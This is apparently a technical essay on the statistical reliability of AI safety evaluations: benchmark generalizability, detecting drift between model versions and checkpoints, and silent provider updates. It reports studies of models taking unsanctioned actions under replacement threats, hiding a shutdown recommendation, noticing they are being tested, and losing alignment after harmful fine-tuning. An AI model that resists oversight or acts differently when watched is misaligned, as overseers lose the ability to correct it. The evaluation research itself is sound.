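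Averaging over judges removes only the errors they don't share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The models agreed with one another more than with expert human raters. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, and combining models made the ratings match pupils' learning less well. Similarly, if all the language models on a panel overlooked the same kind of deception, the measured deception rate would be wrong even though the coefficient was high.

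### A G-study of safety benchmarks

The most direct application of the theory to safety scores is by Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The study gave 2,617 test items to six models: Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every item in four ways:

- directly, with a single request
- through ReAct, a loop in which the model can reason and call simple tools
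- with a second copy of the model as a critic
- through map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls and combines the results

The items came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and a third set tests for sycophancy. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. A program scored the multiple-choice answers on the first three, and a language model judged the responses on the fourth.

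On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. These averages combine large effects in opposite directions. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's safe rate by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Much of the map-reduce result may come from the answer format. Gringras inspected the partial questions that map-reduce sent out and found that at most 4% still included the answer options, so nearly all had become open-ended. In a separate test on matched items, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended form raised the safe rate from 33.7% to 53.3% for sycophancy and from 94.3% to 99.2% for bias. The G-study does not include format as a facet, so the effects of format are mixed in with those of scaffolds and benchmarks.

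The G-study treats models as the objects of measurement, and scaffolds and benchmarks as random facets. It uses 80 safety rates, one for each combination of five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks. It excludes Gemini because Gemini has no valid sycophancy scores. The generalizability coefficient for a model's average score is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The model-by-benchmark interaction makes up 58.8% of the random variance, so how a model compares with the others depends heavily on the benchmark.

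That percentage evidently leaves out both differences in average difficulty between benchmarks and variation between individual answers. In Gringras's breakdown of all 60,112 individual answers, the benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance, the model-by-benchmark interaction 1.9%, the model 1.5% and the scaffold 0.5%. Most of the rest is variation between answers from the same combination of model, benchmark and scaffold.

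A D-study projects a coefficient of 0.51 for 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, with nearly all of the gain coming from adding benchmarks. The published figures imply that unlimited scaffolds with the same four benchmarks would leave the coefficient below 0.3, and that reaching 0.70 with 8 scaffolds would take between 25 and 30 benchmarks. The uncertainty in the original estimate carries over to all these projections.

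### From 0.000 to 0.251

An earlier forum post about the same project, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a coefficient of 0.000, with an interval from 0 to 0.752. It concluded that safety rankings "reverse completely" between benchmarks and that no overall safety score could have any reliability.

In that analysis, Gemini had a very low sycophancy score because only 6.0% of its direct answers resisted the user's opinion. Gringras later found that all 2,000 answers in Gemini's sycophancy data came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. One row of the table therefore combined results from two models, which would exaggerate how much a model's standing changes between benchmarks. The revised paper removes these answers and some smaller batches of faulty records. Rerunning the new analysis on the uncleaned data again gives 0.00, so the cleaning accounts for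 the change. The change isn't just due to dropping Gemini altogether, because a method that tolerates missing data and keeps Gemini's three valid benchmarks gives 0.37.

The original coefficient of zero was also weaker evidence than it appeared. The estimated variance between models was slightly negative (−0.00034), and the coefficient was zero because negative variance estimates are conventionally set to zero. With that variance at zero, every D-study projection is also zero, however many benchmarks it assumes. The earlier version of the paper nevertheless treated these flat projections as a sign that there was no common disposition to measure.

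Five models are too few to settle the question either way. Even if an evaluator knew each model's exact average, a 95% interval for the variance among models in general would run from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate, assuming a normal distribution. Adding test items can't narrow that range. Gringras's interval comes from drawing five models at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, so each draw contains only about 3.4 different models on average. The coefficient exceeded 0.70 in 18.4% of the draws. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimated coefficient from 0.251 to 0.58.

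Data from five models can still support claims about those five. Under map-reduce, sycophancy shifted in opposite directions in Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. Each shift was measured on about 500 items, where sampling noise has a standard deviation of 3 points or less. That is enough to reject any general rule that map-reduce either increases or decreases sycophancy. Nobody has shown that an average of these four benchmarks is reliable, which matters to anyone who wants to base a release decision on that average.

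### Which conditions change behaviour

A variance component shows how much a facet matters, but not which of its conditions raise the rate of bad behaviour. To find those conditions, an evaluator can vary specific features of the test and estimate the effect of each. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Propensity Inference*, using 23 models, 11 simulated environments and 628,653 samples. Each environment gave the model a chance to act against what people wanted, for example by hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down.

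The team varied 12 factors. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals, such as a conflict of goals with humans, a threat of replacement, or human review of its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and instructions to act independently. Fully crossing the factors would have required more than seven million combinations for each model and environment, so the team drew the value of each factor at random for every sample. A Bayesian logistic regression then estimated the effects:

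log-odds of unsanctioned action = baseline for this model and environment + effect of factor 1 + … + effect of factor 12

Log-odds suit rare behaviour. A rise from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does a rise from 33% to 50%, although the second is 17 times as large in percentage points.

Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the variation the regression explained, and for 30% to 70% of it in most models. Järviniemi and colleagues found no trend in this share as models became more capable, but some evidence that more capable models react more to goal conflicts. Where stating a goal or adding a conflict had a clear effect, it was the expected one in 92% of cases. Whether the action would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't calculating consequences. However, the team warns that this factor was often subtler in the text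 than the threats and conflicts.

For comparing models, the consistency of a factor's effect across models matters as much as its size. A factor that raises every model's rate equally makes the absolute rates less accurate but doesn't change the ranking. Irrelevant text, however, made unsanctioned behaviour more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's, so a tester could change how the two compare by writing longer scenarios.

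The first versions of the study's environments produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, and the team adjusted them until some appeared, so the study does not estimate how often these models misbehave in ordinary use. To avoid favouring one explanation, the team tried each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. Some models, most often the Claude 4.5 models, also wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and several of the factors changed how often they did so. A factor's effect on behaviour could therefore come partly from its effect on evaluation awareness.

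Rewording alone has less predictable effects. In a five-day project on a training course for AI safety researchers, a small team tested 14 models for dishonesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy, using 26 variations of each prompt. Models scored fairly consistently when given the same prompt again, but a model that looked badly misaligned on honesty could look fine on sycophancy. Rewording shifted sycophancy scores more than repetition did in almost every model, but the difference was less clear in the other two tests. Few rewordings shifted scores in a consistent direction, though hypothetical framing did make models more sycophantic. The project started from only seven base prompts, and many scores were close to 0 or 1, so it is better evidence that wording can matter than of how much.

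### One safety score or several

Gringras argues that because the coefficient is low, evaluators should report each benchmark separately and publish no overall safety score. But there is little reason to expect these benchmarks to agree. Flattering a user and relying on a stereotype are different failings, and training might fix one without affecting the other. A low coefficient for "overall safety" would then mean that the tests measure several dispositions, and they may measure each one well.

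Generalizability theory can express this objection by treating the benchmarks as fixed. If the claim concerns a model's average on these four tests and no others, the model-by-benchmark interaction stops being error and becomes part of the signal:

signal = σ²(model) + σ²(model by benchmark)/4

The paper does not report this version of the coefficient, but its published figures imply a value of about 0.9. The 80 safety rates therefore measure the average on these four tests fairly well, even though they are a poor measure of a general tendency to be safe.

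Differences between traits can't explain all of the disagreement, because some of it appears within a single disposition. On the matched sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 scored highest in multiple-choice form and Opus 4.6 scored highest in open-ended form, although with only 70 items some of that difference could be noise. The G-study has only one benchmark for each disposition, so it can't show how much of the 58.8% comes from real differences in character and how much comes from the particular tests used.

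A better design would use several benchmarks for each disposition, say three tests of sycophancy, three of bias and three of refusal. If models kept the same order across the three sycophancy tests but not between sycophancy and bias, the low overall coefficient would reflect separate traits. If the sycophancy tests ranked the models differently, the problem would lie in the measurement. Estimating either variance well would take many more than five models.

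Capability tests give some support to pooling. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks raises the reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75. Their pooled estimates also predicted rankings on four outside benchmarks better than a simple average did. Agent tasks apparently draw on a shared ability. Safety tests might also have a common factor, but it could be general capability rather than safety. Gringras cites earlier work in which safety scores correlated strongly with general capability. A composite safety score could therefore be reliable because it ranks models by capability.

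An overall score can also be defensible when no common trait underlies its components. A consumer price index is useful even when rent and food prices move in opposite directions, because its weights reflect what households spend. A safety index could work the same way if it weighted each kind of failure by how much harm it does. Gringras's pooled rates instead weight each benchmark by its number of items, so TruthfulQA (817 items) counts for more than sycophancy (500 items), regardless of harm.

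## Testing whether two versions of a model differ

The developer's first checkpoint gave 8 misaligned answers on 200 prompts, and the next gave 14 on the same prompts. To judge whether the model changed, the developer needs the standard error of the difference between the two rates. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt reduces that error. A power calculation then gives the smallest change the test could reliably have detected.

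### Paired answers and whole questions

For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts the first version's result from the second's, then averages the differences. The effect of prompts that provoke both versions equally drops out, which leaves the relative error of generalizability theory, once for each version:

error variance of the gap = 2 × [σ²(cp)/n_p + σ²(s)/(n_p × n_s)]

In the developer's six-checkpoint study, the estimated checkpoint-by-prompt variance, σ²(cp), was 50 and the estimated sampling variance, σ²(s), was 300. With 200 prompts and one answer to each, the error variance is 2 × (0.25 + 1.5) = 3.5. The standard error, meaning the standard deviation of the gap over repeated tests, is about 1.9 points. A 95% interval for the three-point gap runs from about −0.7 to 6.7, so the two checkpoints could well have the same true rate. With five answers per prompt, the standard error falls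 to about 1.0 and the interval for the same gap would run from 0.9 to 5.1.

Many test sets contain several wordings of each question, and this is where intervals most easily come out too narrow. A model that resists shutdown in one wording will probably resist it in the next, so six paraphrases of 30 questions hold less information than 180 separate questions. The usual remedy is to resample whole questions:

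1. Keep all the answers to one question together, including every paraphrase, every repeat and both versions of the model.
2. Draw 30 questions at random from the 30, allowing repeats, and compute the average difference.
3. Do this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that the similarity between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which makes the correct interval up to about 1.7 times as wide as the naive one. One well-known test for broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning has only eight questions. Kaplan points out that it therefore provides only eight independent units, however many answers a researcher collects.

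### The smallest change a test can find

A comparison that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small. The minimum detectable drift is the true change that a test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error of the gap

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate must lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true change must lie another 0.84 beyond that for the estimate to be significant 80% of the time. For the developer's single-answer test, the smallest change that can be detected this reliably is 5.2 points. If the misalignment rate rose from 4% to 7%, that test would detect the change only about a third of the time. Five answers per prompt lower the smallest reliably detectable change to 2.9 points, and 1,000 prompts with one answer each lower it to 2.3. Halving it takes four times as many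 prompts. An evaluator who considers a missed change worse than a false alarm can choose 90% power instead, which raises the smallest detectable change by 16%.

Differences in rare behaviour take far more data to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. Published rates of misalignment after fine-tuning are often in this range.

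To claim that a model has not changed, the evaluator needs an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval for the gap. The level is 90% because the test checks for a rise and a fall separately, each at 5%. For the developer's two checkpoints, the 90% interval runs from about −0.1 to 6.1, so the bound is 6.1 points. An evaluator who would tolerate a change of up to 5 points can't yet call the checkpoints equivalent. The evaluator should fix the tolerable range before seeing the data. Kaplan used ±5 points as a reference but did not commit to it before measuring.

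### Checking the instrument on known changes

Kaplan built a test along these lines and tried it on drift of known strength. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, and the other was Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful while keeping the questions and the amount of training fixed.

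Three sets of questions measured the result. The self-interest set tests whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need. The oversight set tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. These two sets each have 30 questions in six paraphrases. The third set has 35 questions, without paraphrases, from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Llama 3.3 70B judged the replies.

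Each version of a model answered every question twice. Comparing the two runs is a null test, because the true difference is zero. On self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, which is the 5% expected from a correct test. It excluded zero in 1 of 40 on oversight and in none on harmful requests. The intervals are therefore about right for noise within one session on one server. This test does not measure other kinds of noise, such as differences between servers. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different rented servers, its score moved by up to about 3 points.

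Precision varied widely between the three sets, as these minimum detectable drifts in percentage points show:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful vs. correct advice | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful vs. correct advice | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, correct advice vs. unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

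Across all of Kaplan's comparisons of this kind, the smallest drift the harmful-request set could detect ranged from 11 to 23 points, so a model could become considerably more willing to help with harmful requests without the test detecting it. The 3-point figure makes the test look slightly more sensitive than it is. Qwen with reasoning gives the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, so its answers vary little, but a given change in the model also moves the score less near the top of the scale.

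The judge contributed little of the noise. Kaplan had it score 600 replies a second time, and it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. In paired comparisons on self-interest, the judge accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability, while the models' randomness accounted for 73 to 96%. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better judge.

That calculation covers only a judge's random errors. Kaplan argues that consistent errors mostly cancel, because the same judge makes them on both versions, and that a judge can therefore be weaker than the model it scores. The cancellation is incomplete, though. If a judge catches the same share of bad answers in both versions (its sensitivity) and clears the same share of good ones (its specificity), then

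measured change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

In Kaplan's check on medical advice, the judge cleared every correct answer but flagged only 77% of the harmful ones. A measured rise of 42 points would then correspond to a true rise of about 55 points. Such a judge will understate real drift, but it won't make an unchanged model appear to have drifted.

The argument also holds only if the same judge scores both versions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as judges and found that about 5 of 45 pairs of ranked systems changed order between them. On a rerun, one judge changed its verdict on 5% of items and the other on 15%. If the evaluator stores the old version's replies, one judge can score them together with the new version's.

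### Choosing the baseline and the dispositions

Kaplan mostly compared each harmful fine-tune with one trained on correct advice only. Harmless training can also weaken refusals, so the choice of baseline matters. After training on correct medical advice, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than the unmodified model's, and the rate for Qwen without reasoning fell by 31 points. A developer who wants to know whether particular data did damage needs a matched control like Kaplan's, but one deciding whether to release the new model needs to compare it with the old one, since users will experience the whole change.

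An overall score can miss a change confined to a few dispositions. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dispositions with 47 questions. The overall score changed by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Picking the largest of seven changes exaggerates its size, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study, where self-interest fell by 12 points in the same comparison.

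### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Kaplan's main finding is about Qwen's reasoning setting. The table gives the change in the self-interest score, in percentage points, relative to the model fine-tuned on correct advice. Negative numbers mean the model was less aligned.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
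| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged, with an equivalence bound of 2.9 points. With reasoning off, the same weights were 30 points less aligned (95% interval 21 to 40). The model gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

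Part of the contrast between the two settings comes from a ceiling effect. The model trained on correct advice scored 88% without reasoning and 97% with it, and a score closer to 100% falls less for the same shift in log-odds. At 75%, harmful training lowered the score without reasoning by 30 points. An equal shift in log-odds would have lowered the score with reasoning by about 12 points, but it fell by only 1.2, so the ceiling can't explain that result. At 100%, the same calculation predicts a fall of about 20 points with reasoning, and the actual fall was 12, so the ceiling accounts for most of the contrast there.

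Kaplan interprets this to mean that the drift was in the weights all along and that reasoning kept it out of the answers. To support this, Kaplan measured how far the model's internal activations had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. At 75% harmful advice, they had moved 71% of the distance to the fully harmful fine-tune, the same fraction as the behaviour without reasoning. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning switched off. Harmless changes also affect the readings, since training on correct advice moved them about twice as far as the harmful content then did.

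The result can also be read as two configurations with different dispositions, because the reasoning setting is one of the conditions that define a disposition. Kaplan lists as one possible explanation that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, changed how Qwen answers directly but left its behaviour after reasoning largely alone. The model rarely reached a misaligned conclusion in its reasoning and then hid it. In the 75% fine-tune, misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies.

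Further experiments narrow the possible explanations but don't settle on one. Allowing 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off unfinished, reduced the drift at 75% from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots reduced it from 23 points to 15, although Kaplan treats that comparison as exploratory. The content of the reasoning evidently matters, and having a reasoning phase at all may matter too. A more direct test would be to fine-tune the model on harmful answers that include reasoning. If the gap between the settings then disappeared, the format of the training data would be the likely cause.

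The second reading is safer to put in a test report because it is limited to the two rates. But the rate without reasoning is informative even about a product that always reasons. As the harmful share grew, the change appeared first without reasoning, and it appeared with reasoning only at 90%. Operators also shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so Kaplan recommends testing with and without reasoning and reporting how long the model could reason.

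How far this carries over to other models is unknown. Both models are small, and Kaplan induced the drift on purpose and trained on most of the mixtures only once. The scores with reasoning on leave out unfinished replies. When Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, and even the fine-tune on correct advice ran out at least once on 30% of the prompts. In a separate experiment that cut long reasoning short and made the model answer, Kaplan did find a drift of about 4 points at 75%. The reference model for the scores with reasoning on ran on a different server, so the 2.9-point bound leaves out variation between servers.

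### Models that change under the same name

Kaplan could run the old and new weights side by side. Someone who tests a commercial model through its provider usually can't, because only stored answers from the old version remain. The two versions are then tested on different days, so any difference between days also affects the comparison.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour without corresponding public disclosure. The provider may have changed the model's weights or the way it serves the model, such as the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), the safety filters, the reasoning budget or the routing of requests between models.

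A model's name is limited evidence of which version a researcher is testing. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer model. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" stood for ten releases over 19 months. DeepSeek documented these releases publicly, but a researcher who assumed the name meant a fixed model would have been wrong. Other names refer to one fixed snapshot. All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offer dated or versioned names, but none lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one described in its safety report.

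The best-known early comparison is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recount in *Test Before You Deploy* that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. That measure is sensitive to format, since a correct program fails if the model adds anything around it that isn't code. Chen and colleagues also reported how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again (2.8% and 7.0%), which Kaplan calls the closest published counterpart of a null test.

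A longer comparison gave more mixed results. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test after a year. Of four models from September 2025, only one was still available under its old name in the same way. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. An audit based on the first test would therefore still have been right about the direction of the bias a year later, but not about its size. Facchini uses "version drift" for cases where the provider serves the same model differently, but behaviour alone can't establish that the weights stayed the same.

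### Three cases from 2026

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found by accident that a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o answered the trolley problem differently nine days apart. On March 5, it answered "yes" to pulling the lever in 30% of 1,000 requests. On March 14, with the same prompt and settings, it did so in 14% of 100 requests. The gap is more than four standard errors, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain it. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or another part of its serving system, but did not record the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI returns to identify the serving configuration.

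The change is well supported for that one prompt but is little evidence about GPT-4o's moral dispositions in general. When Himmelreich described the scenario in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, 99 to 100% of the same model's answers were yes. The original wording often led to refusals or evasive replies, and a small adjustment to a filter could plausibly change many of those. Because the test has only one question, resampling whole questions cannot measure how much the result depends on the choice of question.

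*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) offers a better basis for comparison. The study put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in many logically equivalent forms, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. Over seven weeks, a measure of the model's pull towards the first option shifted by 0.091, on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull. The least stable part of the system was how much the model reasoned when the amount was left up to it. Given Kaplan's results, a change in the amount of reasoning could move any disposition score even if the weights stay fixed. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic documents names from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards as fixed snapshots. If so, the change came from how the model was served, but Huang's data can't confirm this.

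Huang also sent other models identical prompts days or weeks apart, which amounts to a null test across time. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 97.5% of its answers after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated 98.8% after two. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated only 85.6% after 3 to 14 days, but its average moral stance moved by 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its agreement rate was no higher after three days than after two weeks, which fits sampling noise better than gradual change.

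*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) describes the most dramatic and least secure case. An agent chose among 11 ways of answering, such as working step by step or drawing analogies, and shifted towards those that GPT-4o preferred as judge. Liu measured how far preferences learned on text tasks carried over to visual ones, with 0 meaning no carry-over and anything above 0.5 counted as strong. Eight runs in May averaged 1.18. Eight runs in June with the same snapshot name all gave exactly 0.

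Both batches reached GPT-4o through a third-party proxy that could have changed or failed on its own, although Liu calls a silent model update the "only plausible explanation". In a rerun on June 27 through a different service, the effect was about as strong as before. The paper describes this rerun as a completed replication on the official interface, but elsewhere says that nobody attempted such a replication.

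The exact zeros are also suspicious. The agent draws its strategies at random and adjusts its preferences after each verdict, so even a judge that chose at random should have produced some differences. Eight exact zeros seem more likely to mean that the verdicts never reached the agent than that the judge's preferences changed. The paper excludes another all-zero GPT-4o result as a data artifact. A result found in May was absent in June, but it is not known whether OpenAI changed anything.

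### Telling a change of weights from a change in serving

Serving faults can change a model's behaviour without any new training. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025 that degraded Claude Sonnet 4, including a routing error that affected up to 16% of requests and a fault that inserted stray characters into answers. They also report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, while the next day's version failed one, which they take as a hint of silent infrastructure changes. This is much weaker evidence because they ran each prompt by hand only three to five times, and ordinary sampling noise could produce the same result.

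Outsiders rarely get such confirmation, but they can gather evidence for or against a silent update. The most useful step is to measure the ordinary variation between days before looking for drift. This is easy to get wrong. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), for example, every chatbot's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. However, the two runs on a day used identical prompts, while the order of the items changed from one day to the next, so the order alone could explain the extra difference. A fair null test has to vary everything that the real comparison varies, except the version.

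Logging the system fingerprint also helps, because a serving change becomes much more likely if the fingerprint changes on the same day as the answers. A result that reverses within weeks is more likely to come from a temporary fault or a different route than from retrained weights. An evaluator can also send the same prompts through two services, as Liu eventually did, or run an open-weight model on fixed hardware as a control for errors in the test software.

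Providers could show more directly whether a model has changed. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can confirm that two tests used the same version. Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider or host in their survey that does this. They also found that six of the nine model providers have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could be read as prohibiting it, which may discourage outsiders from running the repeated tests that would reveal an unannounced update.

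## Following a disposition across training checkpoints

Testing two checkpoints can show that they differ, but not whether the difference will last. To find that out, a developer needs a series of checkpoints from the same run, all tested in the same way. Each score in the series is a sum of three parts:

score = trend + checkpoint noise + sampling noise

Drift is the trend in scores over training. Checkpoint noise comes from the weights of a particular checkpoint, so it would be the same if the developer tested that checkpoint again, while sampling noise would differ. A plot of scores against training steps shows only the sum of drift and both kinds of noise, so the developer has to estimate each one.

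### Splitting the curve into its parts

Suppose the developer tests ten checkpoints from late in a run and collects 400 independent answers from each. The misalignment rate averages 10%, shows no trend, and has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points across the checkpoints. The rate and the number of answers determine the sampling noise:

sampling noise = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 points

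Variances add up but standard deviations don't, so the subtraction uses squares:

checkpoint variance = 2.5² − 1.5² = 6.25 − 2.25 = 4.0

The checkpoint noise therefore has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and the reliability of the scores for ranking these checkpoints is 4.0/6.25, or 0.64. If the developer repeated the whole test, the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.64. The scores would put two randomly chosen checkpoints in the right order about 80% of the time.

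A checkpoint that stands out is usually closer to the average than it looks. With a reliability of 0.64, the best estimate for a checkpoint that scores 5 points above the average is about 3 points above. The exaggeration is larger on smaller tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of post-training with reinforcement learning, describes peaks on a 36-question test that shrank by 7 to 11 points when the team used 500 samples. The exaggeration matters most to a developer who picks the best-scoring checkpoint for release.

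Ten checkpoints give only a rough estimate of checkpoint noise. Sampling noise alone would produce a spread of 2.5 points or more only about 0.3% of the time, so some checkpoint noise is almost certainly present. But the 95% interval for that noise runs from about 0.8 to 4.3 points, assuming normally distributed scores, and the reliability could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.89.

The subtraction also depends on how the developer ran the tests. If all ten checkpoints answered the same 400 prompts, the figure of 1.5 points overstates the noise, and the developer should instead subtract the relative error from generalizability theory. The figure understates the noise if different checkpoints ran on different servers. Kaplan's unmodified model moved by up to about 3 points between servers, and a shift like that would look like checkpoint noise in this calculation.

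If the scores rise or fall over the run, the developer fits a trend and applies the same subtraction to the scatter around it. Checkpoint noise makes trends much harder to establish. With ten evenly spaced checkpoints and a scatter of 2.5 points, a straight-line rise must reach about 5.7 points from first to last to be statistically significant. A developer who counted only the sampling noise would wrongly accept a rise of 2.9 points. Collecting unlimited answers from each checkpoint would lower the 5.7-point threshold only to about 4.6, so testing more checkpoints would help more.

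That calculation assumes the noise at one checkpoint is independent of the noise at the next. Closely spaced checkpoints share most of their training, so slow random drift in the weights can look like a trend. A straight line also fits badly when a behaviour appears suddenly, as misalignment sometimes does.

### Checkpoint noise on capability benchmarks

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, provides the most detailed measurements of checkpoint noise. Over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. Thirty normally distributed scores usually span about four standard deviations, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points.

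To compare this with other kinds of noise, the team trained 20 more models of the same size, ten with different starting weights and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks with noisy late checkpoints also tended to vary more across starting weights (R² = 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship) and data orders (R² = 0.86). Late-checkpoint noise was most closely related to noise over a whole run (R² = 0.95). The team measured whole-run noise as the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next, minus the average improvement so that steady learning would not count as noise.

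These figures mean that a developer can use late checkpoints from a single run to find out which benchmarks are noisy, without training more models. But because the figures only compare benchmarks with one another, they don't show that checkpoint noise and seed noise are the same size, so the scatter of late checkpoints can't serve as the margin of error for a retrained model.

Heineman and colleagues studied which benchmarks help developers choose training data by testing small models. A useful benchmark ranks small models in the same order as larger models trained on the same data. The ratio of signal (the spread of scores between models) to noise predicted this well, with a correlation of 0.79, while neither signal nor noise did so alone. This ratio is closely related to reliability. Averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints also helped, raising the share of pairs ranked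 correctly from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of all 30 benchmarks.

Measuring the noise takes a fair number of checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues consider 20 adequate for 34 of 39 benchmark scores, because the estimate from 20 nearly always fell within 20% of the estimate from 30. But they drew the 20 from the same 30, which inflates the agreement. If scores are independent and normally distributed, an estimate from 20 checkpoints falls within 20% of the true value only about 78% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 50 checkpoints.

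*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the same institute, applied the method to the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model with 13 billion parameters. The developers replaced 1,000-question subsets with the full benchmark where it was available. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between favouring the more common answer and the less common one. Adding questions would not have solved this, since the switch affects the whole set at once. CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict the inputs and outputs of code, was too noisy to include in the average, so they kept it as a separate score.

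All of these are capability benchmarks. A safety evaluator can measure noise in the same way but should be slower to discard a noisy test. A benchmark that swings between checkpoints is of little use for choosing training data, but a developer needs to know if a model's refusal rate swings, because any of those checkpoints could become the product. Reporting the noisy score separately, as *Olmo 3* does with CruxEval, keeps that information. The problem with BoolQ could also affect propensity tests that ask a model to agree or disagree, since a slight shift towards "yes" would change many answers together.

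Smoothing scores by merging checkpoints has a similar limitation. *MaP* (2025) found that scores of single pretraining checkpoints fluctuated sharply even late in training, and that merging the weights of 4 to 8 checkpoints made the scores much steadier. But a merged model has new weights, so its rate of deception might differ from that of every checkpoint merged into it, including the one the developer plans to release.

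### The missing analysis for propensities

Nobody appears to have published the same breakdown for a propensity such as deception or refusal. The closest work is *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on several datasets and measured the misalignment rate every 10 steps. Their held-out test data covers 36 runs with 13 checkpoints each. Of these 468 checkpoints, 217 had a misalignment rate above 6%, which the researchers labelled dangerous.

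The study aimed to find a low-compute warning signal in the models' internal activations, so it does not separate checkpoint noise from sampling noise. An evaluator could separate them by testing every checkpoint twice. The difference between a checkpoint's two scores gives the sampling noise, and the remaining scatter around the trend is checkpoint noise.

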